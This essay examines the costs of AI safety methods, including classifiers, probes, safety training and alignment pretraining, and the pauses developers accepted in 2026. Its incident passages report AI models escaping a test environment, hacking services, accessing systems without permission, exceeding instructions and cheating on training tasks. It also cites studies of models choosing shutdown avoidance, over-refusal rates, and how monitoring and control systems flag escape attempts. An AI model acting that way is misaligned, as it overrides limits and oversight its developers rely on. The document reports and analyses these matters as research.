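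Debate between AI systems, for example, takes a lot of work to judge, since a judge has to follow several rounds of argument to settle one question. There is also some evidence that it works. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debates about stories that the judges could not read in full. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one.

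But Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found that debate's advantage depended on the task. Debate helped when the debaters could read something the judge could not. When both had the same information, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone. Given these results, a developer could reasonably decide that debate isn't ready.

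Developers also might not need debate yet, because software can grade so much of the work used in training. If debate is only needed for problems that are harder to judge, its absence from today's products shows little about whether developers will use it once they have those problems. They may also have tried it in training and kept the results private. The evidence doesn't show whether cost or one of these other explanations is the reason, so debate is a poor example for critics who say that developers reject working methods because they are expensive.

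Adversarial training has clearer drawbacks. The developer searches for inputs that make a model fail and trains the model to handle them. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2018) applied this to image-recognition models in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. For one set of photographs, they took seven steps to construct an attack each time they updated the model, so training needed roughly eight times as much computation. The model's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from about 95% to 87%. Against a strong attack, it was right only about 46% of the time, although that was far better than an ordinary model.

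Adversarial training on this scale was therefore expensive and only partly effective. If a developer didn't use it, we couldn't tell whether they would refuse to pay eight times as much even for a method that solved the problem, or would pay that much but not for a method that fails more than half the time. Developers do train language models on attacks that testers have found, but they seldom publish how many attacks they use or how much computation they spend. Outsiders can say that developers use some adversarial training, but not that they have rejected it on a large scale.

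Cost alone would be enough to prevent adoption of OpenAI's weight-sparse models. An ordinary language model has billions of internal connections, and most of them affect many behaviours at once, which makes it hard to work out how the model reaches an answer. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small models in which almost all of these connections were zero. They could then find the few connections responsible for a simple skill, such as closing a quotation with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it.

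They estimated that such a model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model with the same abilities. A model that would normally cost $10 million to train would cost $1 billion to $10 billion, and would be similarly expensive to run. No company could sell it at a price close to an ordinary model's.

Yet even if OpenAI could train sparse models for the price of ordinary ones, that would not be enough to put the method into products. The researchers explained simple behaviours in small models, and nobody has shown that people could understand the workings of a sparse model as capable as those that companies sell.

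## How research has lowered the cost of safety methods

The estimated cost of weight-sparse models is for the method as it stood in 2025. If research can lower such costs, some methods that developers don't use today need further development, rather than being permanently unaffordable. One way to find out is to track particular methods over time and see whether the same protection gets cheaper.

### Classifiers that wrongly refuse fewer requests

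Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are separate language models that read a user's request and the main model's reply, and block the conversation if they detect help with dangerous weapons. Their "constitution" is a written list of permitted topics, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as purifying restricted chemicals. Another language model uses the list to write thousands of example conversations, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on these.

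In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) required from the start that their classifiers be affordable to run, let replies appear on the screen as the model wrote them, and rarely block legitimate requests. Their prototype failed badly on the last requirement, as it would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service.

An improved version with the same list of forbidden topics refused about 1.74%. The researchers had greatly expanded the list of permitted topics, so the training data included many more harmless conversations that resemble harmful ones. They also varied the training examples more and adjusted the score at which a classifier blocks a conversation. To save computation, they built the classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model than the prototype used.

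The researchers then tested the improved design with a narrower list covering only chemical weapons. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, the design raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and it added 23.7% to the cost of running the main model. Comparing this increase in refusals with the prototype's 44% would exaggerate the improvement, because the two versions screened for different things.

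A year later, in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) described a system that needs much less computation. They first rebuilt the 2025 design for comparison, then tried a single large classifier that reads each reply together with the request that prompted it. This gave better protection but needed 50% more computation. Two further designs reduced the computation.

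| Design | Computation (rebuilt 2025 design = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt 2025 design | 100 | 0.073% |
| One large classifier that reads request and reply together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, large one if needed | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, large classifier if needed | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The computation figures compare the classifiers with each other, not with Claude. If the rebuilt 2025 design still added 23.7% to the computation needed to run Claude, the final design would add about 0.8%. This estimate is rough because both the classifiers and the models they protected had changed. Testers found serious weaknesses in the final design less often than in any of the others, so Anthropic didn't achieve the savings by accepting a weaker check.

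Refusals fell much less than computation. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% of 2025, but the rebuilt 2025 design refused only 0.073%, so a fairer estimate of the reduction is about a third. The final step cut computation by a factor of eight but slightly increased refusals. With a million requests a day, the final design would refuse about 500 and the one before it about 360. A developer might happily accept 140 more refusals a day for such a large reduction in computation, but the users who are refused don't benefit from it.

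### How the classifiers save computation

The small classifier saves money because most conversations have nothing to do with weapons. Suppose checking a thousand-word conversation costs 3 cents with the large classifier and 1 cent with the small one. Checking 1,000 of these conversations with the large classifier costs $30. If the small classifier checks all of them and passes the most suspicious 10% to the large one, the small classifier costs $10 and the large one costs $3, for a total of $13. These proportions match Anthropic's system, where the small classifier accounted for about 77% of the total cost.

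The small classifier doesn't have to be very accurate. Users don't notice its false alarms because the large classifier makes the final decision, so Anthropic can set the small one to flag anything faintly suspicious.

Routine engineering also lowered costs. Updating the large classifier cut its running cost to about a third, not counting any savings from the small one.

The final design replaces the small classifier with a linear probe. While a language model writes, it calculates thousands of internal numbers, called activations, for each token. A probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get a suspicion score. Because the main model has already calculated the activations, the probe needs little extra computation. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues using Google's open Gemma models, a probe on the largest Gemma 3 model needs about 377,000 calculations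 per token, while a separate classifier built from a much smaller Gemma needs about 8 billion.

In the example with 1,000 conversations, the cost of the first check falls from $10 to almost nothing. Anthropic's probe also sent only 5.5% of conversations to the large classifier, instead of 10%, which cuts the classifier's cost from $3 to $1.65. The total falls from $13 to about an eighth of that, as in the table.

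A probe that scored each token separately would often stop harmless replies because of one odd word. The researchers trained their probe on scores averaged over 16 tokens, so only a run of suspicious text triggers it. The probe and the large classifier tend to make different mistakes, and the system combines their scores before it refuses anything.

### Google's probes

Google DeepMind reached a similar design for a different danger, requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out that checking every request with a second language model could double the cost of a service if the second model were as capable as the first. Their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model.

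Long prompts were the main difficulty. A simple probe averages its scores over the whole prompt, so a short harmful request barely changes the average when it is surrounded by a large amount of computer code. If ten tokens score 1 and the other 99,990 score 0, the average is 0.0001. When the researchers hid harmful requests in very long prompts, this kind of probe missed 99% of them.

A better kind of probe trained on long prompts solved the problem, but training it was 22 times as expensive because the activations did not fit in the chips' memory. The researchers found a cheaper solution, a probe that averages its scores over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average. In the example, this gives a score of 1 instead of 0.0001. Trained only on short prompts, this probe had an overall error rate of 2.64%, compared with 2.38% for the one trained on long prompts.

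Like Anthropic, Kramár and colleagues combined a probe with a language model. The probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. One combination cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash alone and had a lower error rate, although the margins of error were wide.

The error rate is weighted to reflect commercial priorities. A false alarm on an ordinary request counts ten times as much as a missed attack, because attacks are rare and Google wants to block almost no ordinary users. A false alarm on a legitimate cybersecurity question counts for much less. By itself, the probe wrongly flagged more ordinary coding prompts than Flash did (0.7% compared with 0.3%) but fewer short, legitimate security questions (6.7% compared with 14.1%), so programmers would face fewer false alarms with Flash and security specialists would face fewer with the probe.

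Google says this research informed the probes it now uses in Gemini. Both companies built on existing ideas. Researchers introduced linear probes in 2016 and have combined classifiers that need little compute with ones that need more since at least 2001. Google's team also tested its designs against a probe that Anthropic researchers had published in 2025. Because methods can spread between rivals in this way, reducing a method's cost is more useful than persuading one developer to bear it.

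### Savings that miss the specialists

The average refusal rate is a poor measure of how often a classifier refuses people whose work resembles what it is meant to block. Sharma and colleagues found that wrongful refusals increased more noticeably for chemistry questions than for traffic as a whole. If chemists send one request in a thousand, a classifier could refuse a quarter of their requests and add only 0.025 percentage points to the overall rate.

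Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology requests it blocked on this model by about 85%, to reduce false alarms. It still blocked work with both beneficial and harmful uses, such as virology and toxicology. The cut could have come from a more accurate classifier or from a decision to permit more topics. Only the first would be an example of research providing the same protection with fewer false alarms, since permitting more topics would weaken the protection.

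### Recovering what safety training takes away

Unlike adding a classifier, safety training changes the main model and can damage its other abilities. OpenAI repaired much of the damage to InstructGPT by mixing ordinary text into the training. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin and colleagues (2024) studied an even simpler remedy, averaging the model's parameters from before and after RLHF. With equal weighting, a parameter that was 0.2 before and 0.6 after becomes 0.4.

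Young (2026), in *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?*, reports that averaging gave the best compromise between alignment and performance in Lin and colleagues' experiments. Lin and colleagues also tried varying the proportions across the model's layers. Averaging needs hardly any computation, but it undoes some of the alignment along with the damage to performance, so the developer still has to choose how much alignment to give up for better performance.

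New products can bring back a drawback of safety training that researchers had reduced. After developers began selling models that reason at length before answering, *Safety Tax* (Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that safety training harmed reasoning more than other abilities. Developers can't skip the training and rely on the model to think about whether a request is dangerous. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) concludes that advanced reasoning models are often at least as vulnerable to safety problems as other models.

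Researchers have since reduced this performance loss too. Young describes a method by Niu and colleagues (2026) that identifies the internal directions a model uses for general tasks and removes them from each safety update. It lowered performance by less than 1% on most benchmarks, but by up to 2.67% on mathematics and coding. Another method, which confines safety training to a small part of the model's parameters, also lowered performance mainly in those two areas. These losses are small, but many customers buy reasoning models specifically for mathematics and coding.

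### Which losses could research remove?

Young offers a theory of why safety training weakens some abilities more than others, and whether the loss could ever reach zero. The theory treats a model's internal state as a point in space, which training moves in some direction. Safety training need not affect arithmetic if the direction that makes the model safer is at right angles to the one that makes it better at arithmetic, but it may if the two directions overlap.

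Imagine a model with only two internal numbers, where skill at chemistry depends on the first. Suppose the most efficient way to make the model safer is to lower the first number by 0.6 and raise the second by 0.8, a movement of length 1. This change gains 1 unit of safety and loses 0.6 units of chemistry skill. If the developer refuses to lose any chemistry skill, it can change only the second number, and a movement of the same length gains 0.8 units of safety.

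Young defines the tax rate, τ, as the square of the overlap between the safety direction and the directions for the model's abilities. Here it is 0.6² = 0.36. The safety available without changing any ability is then:

Free safety = B × √(1 − τ)

B is the total distance that training may move the model, which was 1 in the example. The formula gives √0.64 = 0.8, as before.

The tax rate τ squares the overlap, so it measures how strongly safety and ability are connected but not whether safety training improves or harms ability. If the safest movement raised the first number by 0.6 instead of lowering it, safety training would improve the model's chemistry, but τ would still be 0.36. A developer needs the sign of the overlap to tell these cases apart.

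Real models have thousands of internal numbers but represent even more concepts, so the directions cannot all be at right angles. Some unrelated concepts overlap only because the model has run out of room. Others overlap because they depend on the same knowledge, and more room would not separate them. If the unrelated abilities point in random directions, the tax rate is approximately:

τ ≈ τ₀ + m / d

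- τ₀ is the irreducible part, which comes from shared knowledge.
- m is the number of abilities that overlap with safety only by chance.
- d is the number of internal numbers in the model's state.

Suppose one ability has an inherent overlap of 0.3 with safety, so that τ₀ is 0.3² = 0.09, and 50 others overlap with safety by chance. With 1,000 internal numbers, the tax rate is about 0.09 + 0.05 = 0.14. With 10,000, it falls to about 0.095. It can't fall below 0.09, however large the model becomes. If the larger model also has ten times as many unrelated abilities, the chance part stays at 0.05 and the tax rate remains about 0.14.

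Young expects arithmetic and translation to overlap with safety by chance, and chemistry and persuasive writing to overlap with it inherently. Persuasive writing and manipulation both require understanding what people believe and which arguments will move them.

The theory is untested. Young notes that several earlier findings fit it but doesn't count them as evidence, because they would fit many other theories too. A proper test would train models of several sizes and measure the loss on each task. Losses that shrink as models get larger would be by chance, and losses that level off would be irreducible.

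Even the loss of ability that no method can remove depends on what the developer means by safety. A model that avoids all discussion of toxins loses more of its ability in chemistry than one that can tell a student's homework from a plan to poison someone. Young acknowledges that such distinctions may need more than one safety direction. A developer could also give chemists a less restricted model, which would preserve that ability for them but require the developer to verify who they are.

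### A method designed for adoption

The classifiers started out expensive and became cheaper. Researchers can also choose a method from the start because its low cost will make developers more likely to adopt it, as Geodesic Research did in *Alignment Pretraining*.

Geodesic started with 2,671 scenarios in which an AI system could act well or badly, such as designing its own successor. For each scenario, it used language models to write about 2,800 documents that show an AI system making the right choice and explain why. The documents imitate news stories, research papers, textbooks and science fiction. Geodesic added them to the ordinary text used to train a model with 6.9 billion parameters, and they made up about 1% of the training text.

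Geodesic then gave each model a choice between two actions in each scenario. The bad action always had some practical attraction for an AI system, such as letting it avoid being shut down. An ordinary model chose the bad action 45% of the time, and the model trained with the extra documents chose it 9% of the time. On 1,503 other questions that Geodesic had kept out of the documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%.

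Much of the difference remained after the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. With a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the bad action 34% of the time and the other model 9%. These figures come from answers to written questions, and don't measure whether such training also changes what a model does in unfamiliar situations.

Each training run took about 20,000 hours on an advanced AI chip, so 1% more text would add roughly 200 hours, plus the cost of writing the documents. Geodesic compared adding text with removing text about AI from the training data, which meant searching the whole collection and replacing about 9% of the documents. Removing text reduced bad choices only from 45% to 31%. Adding text was both easier to fit into normal training and more effective. If easier methods were typically more effective, choosing by cost would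 favour effective methods, but one comparison isn't enough to tell whether they are.

### Costs that depend on the user's language

A small average loss can also hide large losses for people who use a model in a less common language. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) checked whether losses differed between languages in four open models, which anyone can download and modify. They compared each model with a copy from which they had removed the tendency to refuse.

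The researchers used harmless requests that look dangerous, such as how to "kill" a Python process (stop a program). They translated 300 of these from English into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. Another language model judged which of the two answers was more helpful. The table shows how often the judge preferred the modified copy's answer, with ties counted as half.

| Model | English | Average of the other five languages | Difference |
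|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 17.5% | 36.8% | +19.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 | 28.4% | 39.3% | +10.9 points |
| Llama 3.3 | 50.1% | 50.7% | +0.6 points |
| Qwen3 | 57.4% | 47.1% | −10.3 points |

Safety training had greater downsides for non-English speakers in only some of the models Yoon and colleagues tested, although they conclude that the pattern is consistent. The difference is large for Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5, almost absent for Llama 3.3, and reversed for Qwen3. The researchers suggest that Qwen3's safety training has less effect outside English, which would leave those users less protected. But on a test with harmful requests, Qwen3 gave unsafe answers 6.7% of the time in English and between 3.5% and 10.2% in the other languages, and only Korean was clearly worse than English.

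The percentages are also hard to interpret as losses. Gemma 3's original answers beat the modified copy's in every language on average, perhaps because removing the refusals damaged the copy in other ways. The differences between languages are more informative. They arose partly because the judge preferred longer answers, but about 70% of the difference remained for Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 when the researchers compared only answers of similar length. On ordinary requests with no hint of danger, the difference fell to 6.2 points for Gemma 3 and disappeared for Qwen2.5.

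Refusals are easier to interpret. On the hardest set of harmless requests, Gemma 3 refused 22% in English and 53% in Vietnamese, while the modified copy refused none in either language. If 95% of a service's users wrote in English and 5% in Vietnamese, the average refusal rate on such requests would be 23.6%. A developer watching only that average would hardly notice the higher refusal rate in Vietnamese, and would gain little revenue by fixing it.

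When both versions answered, the judge often preferred the copy because its answer was more practical or covered more of the subject. A developer that counted only refusals would miss this loss of quality.

### The methods that nobody followed up

The classifiers are the strongest evidence that research can lower the cost of a safety method. Anthropic kept the same basic method and cut the computation it needs by more than 96% in about a year. Judged by its prototype, the method would have seemed unusable. Safety training is weaker evidence. Researchers have repeatedly reduced the damage it causes, but the damage returned with reasoning models, and some of it may be impossible to remove.

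These are also the methods that researchers kept working on. Suppose they try to make ten expensive methods cheaper, succeed with three and abandon the rest. The three successes lead to further papers and products, while the seven failures may never be written about again after the first paper. Someone who looked only at the methods with later work would find that cost fell every time, even though the true success rate was 30%. A fairer test would be to list every safety method proposed in, say, 2023 and check what each costs today, counting abandoned methods as failures unless someone had shown that their cost fell.

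These results therefore show that particular methods have become less costly, not that the average cost of all the field's methods has fallen. Critics can accept every figure for the classifiers and still argue that researchers reduce the cost of only those methods that companies already want.

The classifiers' origins give that argument some support. Sharma and colleagues developed them to meet commitments in Anthropic's responsible scaling policy. The company had promised to guard against this kind of misuse before it had an affordable way to do so, which gave it a reason to pay for the research. A method that no developer has promised to use may stay expensive because nobody has a similar reason to improve it.

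## Costs that developers have accepted and refused

The costs that developers have accepted and refused are evidence of how much they will pay when no cheap method exists. Suppose a developer delays a product for safety work and loses $10 million in sales. If it expected the work to save it $9 million in lawsuits, the net cost was $1 million, and it was willing to pay at least that much. A refusal shows that a developer was unwilling to pay the net cost, but only if it thought the method would work.

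Companies rarely report the cost of safety methods in dollars. Most of the available figures are weeks of delay, which give only a rough idea of how much companies are willing to pay.

### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic then disclosed three incidents in which its own models had accessed real computer systems without permission. Both companies paused some of their training, as they described in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic's post also describes costs it had accepted earlier that year.

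| Company and date | What it did | Who bore the cost | How long it lasted | What stayed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | Discarded part of the training of Mythos Preview, which had learned to cheat on its tasks | Anthropic, in time and computing | Three days of training lost | Corrected training tasks |
| Anthropic, April | Froze all changes to its reinforcement learning tasks | Its researchers | About a month | Stricter rules and a new review process |
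| Anthropic, spring | Moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new features | Customers waiting for features | Until early summer for most teams | Tighter security |
| Anthropic, summer | Paused higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Its researchers | Several weeks, with some tasks still paused on 31 August | A classifier that looks for escape attempts |
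| OpenAI, summer | Paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Its researchers, and customers waiting for the models | Two weeks, with its largest planned run still on hold on 18 August | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |

The companies used most of these pauses to install a safety method, so the lost weeks are part of what the methods cost. Leike calls this kind of cost a time-to-deployment tax.

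Some of this work also helped the product. By the spring, Anthropic was creating training tasks faster than it could check them. During the April freeze, it found problems in more than 10% of them. Some were broken, and others let a model earn rewards by cheating. A model trained on faulty tasks is likely to be worse at its job and less safe, so on balance the freeze set Anthropic back by less than a month. Better security also protects a company's models from theft.

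OpenAI says its new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no figures. The delay to its main product was short. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of danger in its safety framework. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 16 days after describing the pause. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI built Astra with its largest training run ever, on more than 100,000 chips.

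Continuing also carried a risk for OpenAI, since another break-in would have hurt its reputation. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave safety as the reason for the pause, writing that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities were outpacing safety and alignment. The pause fits that explanation, but it would also have made sense for a company worried only about another scandal.

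OpenAI soon paused again, stopping training of its latest models on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that OpenAI expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI develops, and that lawmakers and technical experts were pressing AI companies to slow down. OpenAI resumed training four weeks later with tighter security and no internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The second pause was twice as long as the two-week pause OpenAI had reported in August, so the company was still willing to delay training after the first.

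### Costs that continue after training resumes

OpenAI's new monitoring is a better test of willingness to pay for safety than a pause, because the company has to keep paying for it. Like Anthropic's latest classifiers, it uses probes that need little compute and pass anything suspicious to larger AI systems, which examine what the model has done. If those systems find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert staff, who are expected to stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

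OpenAI estimates that this monitoring takes about 20% as much computing as the work it monitors. If that work were a quarter of the company's computing, monitoring would add 5% to the total. The 20% figure is still double the performance tax that Leike thought might be prohibitive in a competitive market, and far more than the 0.8% estimated for Anthropic's latest classifiers.

OpenAI can do this partly because customers don't notice it. It introduced the monitoring for training and testing, then extended it in August to every use of Astra with tools, while the model was still unreleased. This fits Leike's view that higher taxes are acceptable inside a lab. But this monitoring is a form of control. Delaney and colleagues thought control would do little for a product's usefulness, and the three companies they studied had published nothing on it by mid-2024. Developers evidently do adopt some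 expensive methods that don't improve the product, at least after an accident.

In October, Anthropic accepted a different kind of continuing drawback when it cut off live web access in its internal evaluations. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic did this after Claude submitted real forms and worked around websites' restrictions during tests and internal use. Anthropic's testers now have a less realistic way to find out how Claude behaves online. Anthropic described the change as a suspension, so the access may return. The suspension restricts testing but does not make Claude itself more careful.

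Restricting a model's release can cost a developer sales. Anthropic's generally available models, such as Claude Fable 5, have classifiers that block prohibited hacking work. Anthropic provides Claude Mythos 5, which runs without those safeguards, only to certain partners. It forgoes revenue from anyone else who would pay for the unrestricted model, and security specialists outside the partner programme can't use it. The amount of revenue forgone is unclear, and selling a capable hacking tool to everyone might well lose Anthropic more through lawsuits than it earned.

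### Promises that became weaker

In a responsible scaling policy, a developer promises to bear future costs without knowing how large they will be. Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026. Voss (2026), in *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines*, calls the revision a downgrade and reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained it to *Time* magazine by citing competitive pressure and the need for flexibility to remain viable. If this report is accurate, one of the company's leaders has confirmed that competition limits what it will promise.

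The revision reduced what Anthropic might have to give up later and left anyone relying on the old promise worse off, but it saved the company no money immediately. Yet only two months later, Anthropic accepted the month-long freeze. One explanation is that Anthropic could end the freeze as soon as its own staff were satisfied, whereas a firm promise to stop might have held it back indefinitely while its rivals carried on. Developers may be willing to give up quite a lot for safety as long as they can decide when the sacrifice ends.

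OpenAI has also been rewriting the framework that defines its "critical" level, including in August, just as Astra approached that level. It says the new approach will extend beyond the old one, so the rules may become stricter. But a developer has made only a weak commitment if it can change its rules once they become burdensome.

In its best-known promise, OpenAI pledged in 2023 to devote 20% of the computing it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning AI systems much more capable than people, as Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. This was a fixed amount, not a share of whatever OpenAI would own later. If the company's computing doubled every year, it would have 16 times as much after four years, and the pledged amount would be only 1.25% of the total.

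Leike, who co-led the team responsible for this work, resigned and complained publicly that OpenAI had put its products ahead of "safety culture and processes". OpenAI disputed this. His complaint suggests that the team had trouble competing with product work, but it doesn't show how much computing the team received. The pledge is therefore poor evidence of what OpenAI was willing to give up for safety.

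### Costs that companies want to share

A developer may refuse to bear a cost alone but accept it if its rivals do the same. Suppose a three-month delay would lose a company $500 million if its rivals kept going, but $100 million if they waited too. A company willing to lose up to $200 million would refuse the delay in the first case and accept it in the second, without having become any more cautious.

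In late 2026 the heads of both companies argued for joint action of this kind. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay in September that called for three steps:

1. Companies should give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees.
2. Democratic governments and industry should together govern the pace of AI development.
3. The United States should seek to coordinate with China on AI safety while keeping its controls on technology exports.

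Anthropic committed itself to the first step whatever its rivals did. The other two need governments.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a possible law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and control of the overall pace. He wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. He also thinks one company can pressure the others. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If he is right, a costly method can attract talented staff, which lowers its net cost.

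Anthropic has also acted alone, delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the main reasons were to improve its models' security and alignment, and that Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei called the delay "very substantial" and that more than 100 staff were moving to safety work. This is stronger evidence of willingness to make sacrifices for safety than the summer's pauses, because Anthropic wasn't responding to an accident. It also goes a little beyond the position in Anthropic's prospectus, which was to join broader measures to slow frontier AI only if the whole industry did.

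Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build later ones. This sets progress back by much less than 14 days, since its researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model would make them 20% faster, they would lose just under three days' work. The wait could grow longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

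On 30 November, the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. The limits would rise over time, but companies would need adequate safeguards in place before each increase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text. The choice of measure matters a good deal because a shared limit reduces each company's cost only if rivals can't evade it.

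### Do the companies mean it?

Some critics expect all of this to give way to commercial pressure. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, Mills (2026) reports for Axios that OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to go public at valuations in the trillions of dollars, and need steadily better models to justify those valuations. Goldman Sachs expects companies to spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years, and the leading developers must earn a profit on their share. Customers can also switch to models that anyone can download, which can be cheaper to run.

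Independent oversight may not be enough to counter these incentives. Mills points out that some evaluators have close ties to the companies they assess and that AI systems are becoming harder to monitor. Government pressure to slow down also looks weak in the United States. President Trump told reporters that the country would not be "putting on brakes".

Alexander rejects the more cynical view that the warnings are a way to advertise powerful products or to get the government to shut out smaller competitors (*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, 2026). He points out that experts with no stake in the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half gave at least a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power. Amodei was also discussing the danger in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

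This is a good reply to the charge that the warnings are invented, but we can't tell from sincere concern how much a company will give up for safety. In one of Alexander's own examples, an adviser whom Amodei had hired at OpenAI suggested in 2017 that AI companies form a coalition to avoid an arms race. The adviser told the *New Yorker* that Brockman kept asking how OpenAI could raise more money and win. Nine years later, Brockman signed a proposal for shared limits. He may have changed his mind, or he may find limits more attractive now that OpenAI is one of the leaders.

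Both companies' decisions in 2026 show that they will accept delays of weeks, but neither is known to have given up its place among the leading developers. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, told Axios that the top companies should avoid using their vast computing power to improve their models. No leading developer has made a sacrifice nearly that large.

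### What more safety computing might buy

Gan, an economist, built a mathematical model of a less drastic version of this choice. In it, an AI company divides its computing power among capability research, safety research, and serving customers. A regulator wants more safety research and has to decide who should give up the computing power for it.

The starting point is 50% for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. Gan assumes that with this split, AI goes from automating programming to outperforming top experts in 18 months, with a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of it. The timetable and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan doesn't treat them as estimates.

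The danger rises as AI becomes more capable, but safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later danger. Adding up the danger over the whole period gives a total, H, and:

Probability of catastrophe = 1 − e^(−H)

A 75% chance of catastrophe corresponds to an H of about 1.39. To reduce H, the company has to learn about safety faster. Gan assumes that half of what it learns at the starting share needs no dedicated computing, because it comes from things like studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of s, the share of computing that goes to safety research:

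Speed of learning = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(s / 5%)

Gan's main case lets customers lose 11.5% of the value of the service they would otherwise receive during the 18 months. In this case, value is proportional to the square root of computing, so customers can give up 22% of their computing for that loss. Their share of computing falls from 45% to 35.2%. Safety research's share nearly triples, from 5% to 14.8%, but learning becomes only 36% faster.

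Gan does better by doing more of the safety research early, because knowledge gained early reduces the danger for longer. H then falls by roughly half, to about 0.71, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. If the starting probability is 25%, it falls to 14%. Capability research continues at full speed in both cases.

Taking computing from capability research instead would give safety researchers more time before each new level of capability. But it would delay the most capable models and the point when the company can turn its research computing over to customers. For a small increase in safety research beyond the 14.8%, Gan finds that taking computing from customers costs the company less if they will eventually get more than 63.5% of the computing. Otherwise, taking it from capability research costs less. The comparison also depends on how much computing research uses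 now. Anthropic's accounts suggest that at least 73% of its computing spending goes on things other than paying customers. With a research share that large, a small cut causes less delay, so taking computing from capability research costs less.

The fall from 75% to 51% depends heavily on how well Gan assumes safety research works. Gan set its effectiveness so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, another judgement based on the AI Futures Project's example. If safety research were less effective, the same amount of computing would reduce the probability less. Gan's main case also assumes that the danger ends once AI outperforms top experts, and that the regulator can tell safety research from capability research, which is difficult in practice.

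The company in Gan's model has no aims of its own and does what the regulator requires, so the result doesn't show what a real developer would do voluntarily. For evidence of that, Gan cites one week of 2026 in which Anthropic used about 6% of its research computing, and an even smaller share of its total computing, for safety. Gan's main case would require well over twice that.

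## Whether cheap methods solve the important problems

How much more developers need to spend on safety depends on how much protection they already get from affordable methods. If cheap methods deal with the worst dangers, a developer that avoids expensive ones loses little. In the statistical model, a developer that chose purely by cost got less protective methods than the field's average only if effective methods tended to cost more (a positive ρ). Nobody has measured ρ for real safety methods, so the evidence is indirect.

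### Profitable alignment work and dangerous AI

A reader of *The case for a negative alignment tax* objected that people use "alignment tax" for at least three quantities. Two of them concern transformative AI, meaning AI that could change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

- **The nearest gap** is how much harder it is to build the nearest safe transformative AI than the nearest dangerous one.
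- **The expected gap** is how much harder transformative AI is likely to be to build if it has to be safe than if it could be either safe or dangerous.
- **The usefulness cost** is how much, on average, effort spent on alignment takes away from what AI can do.

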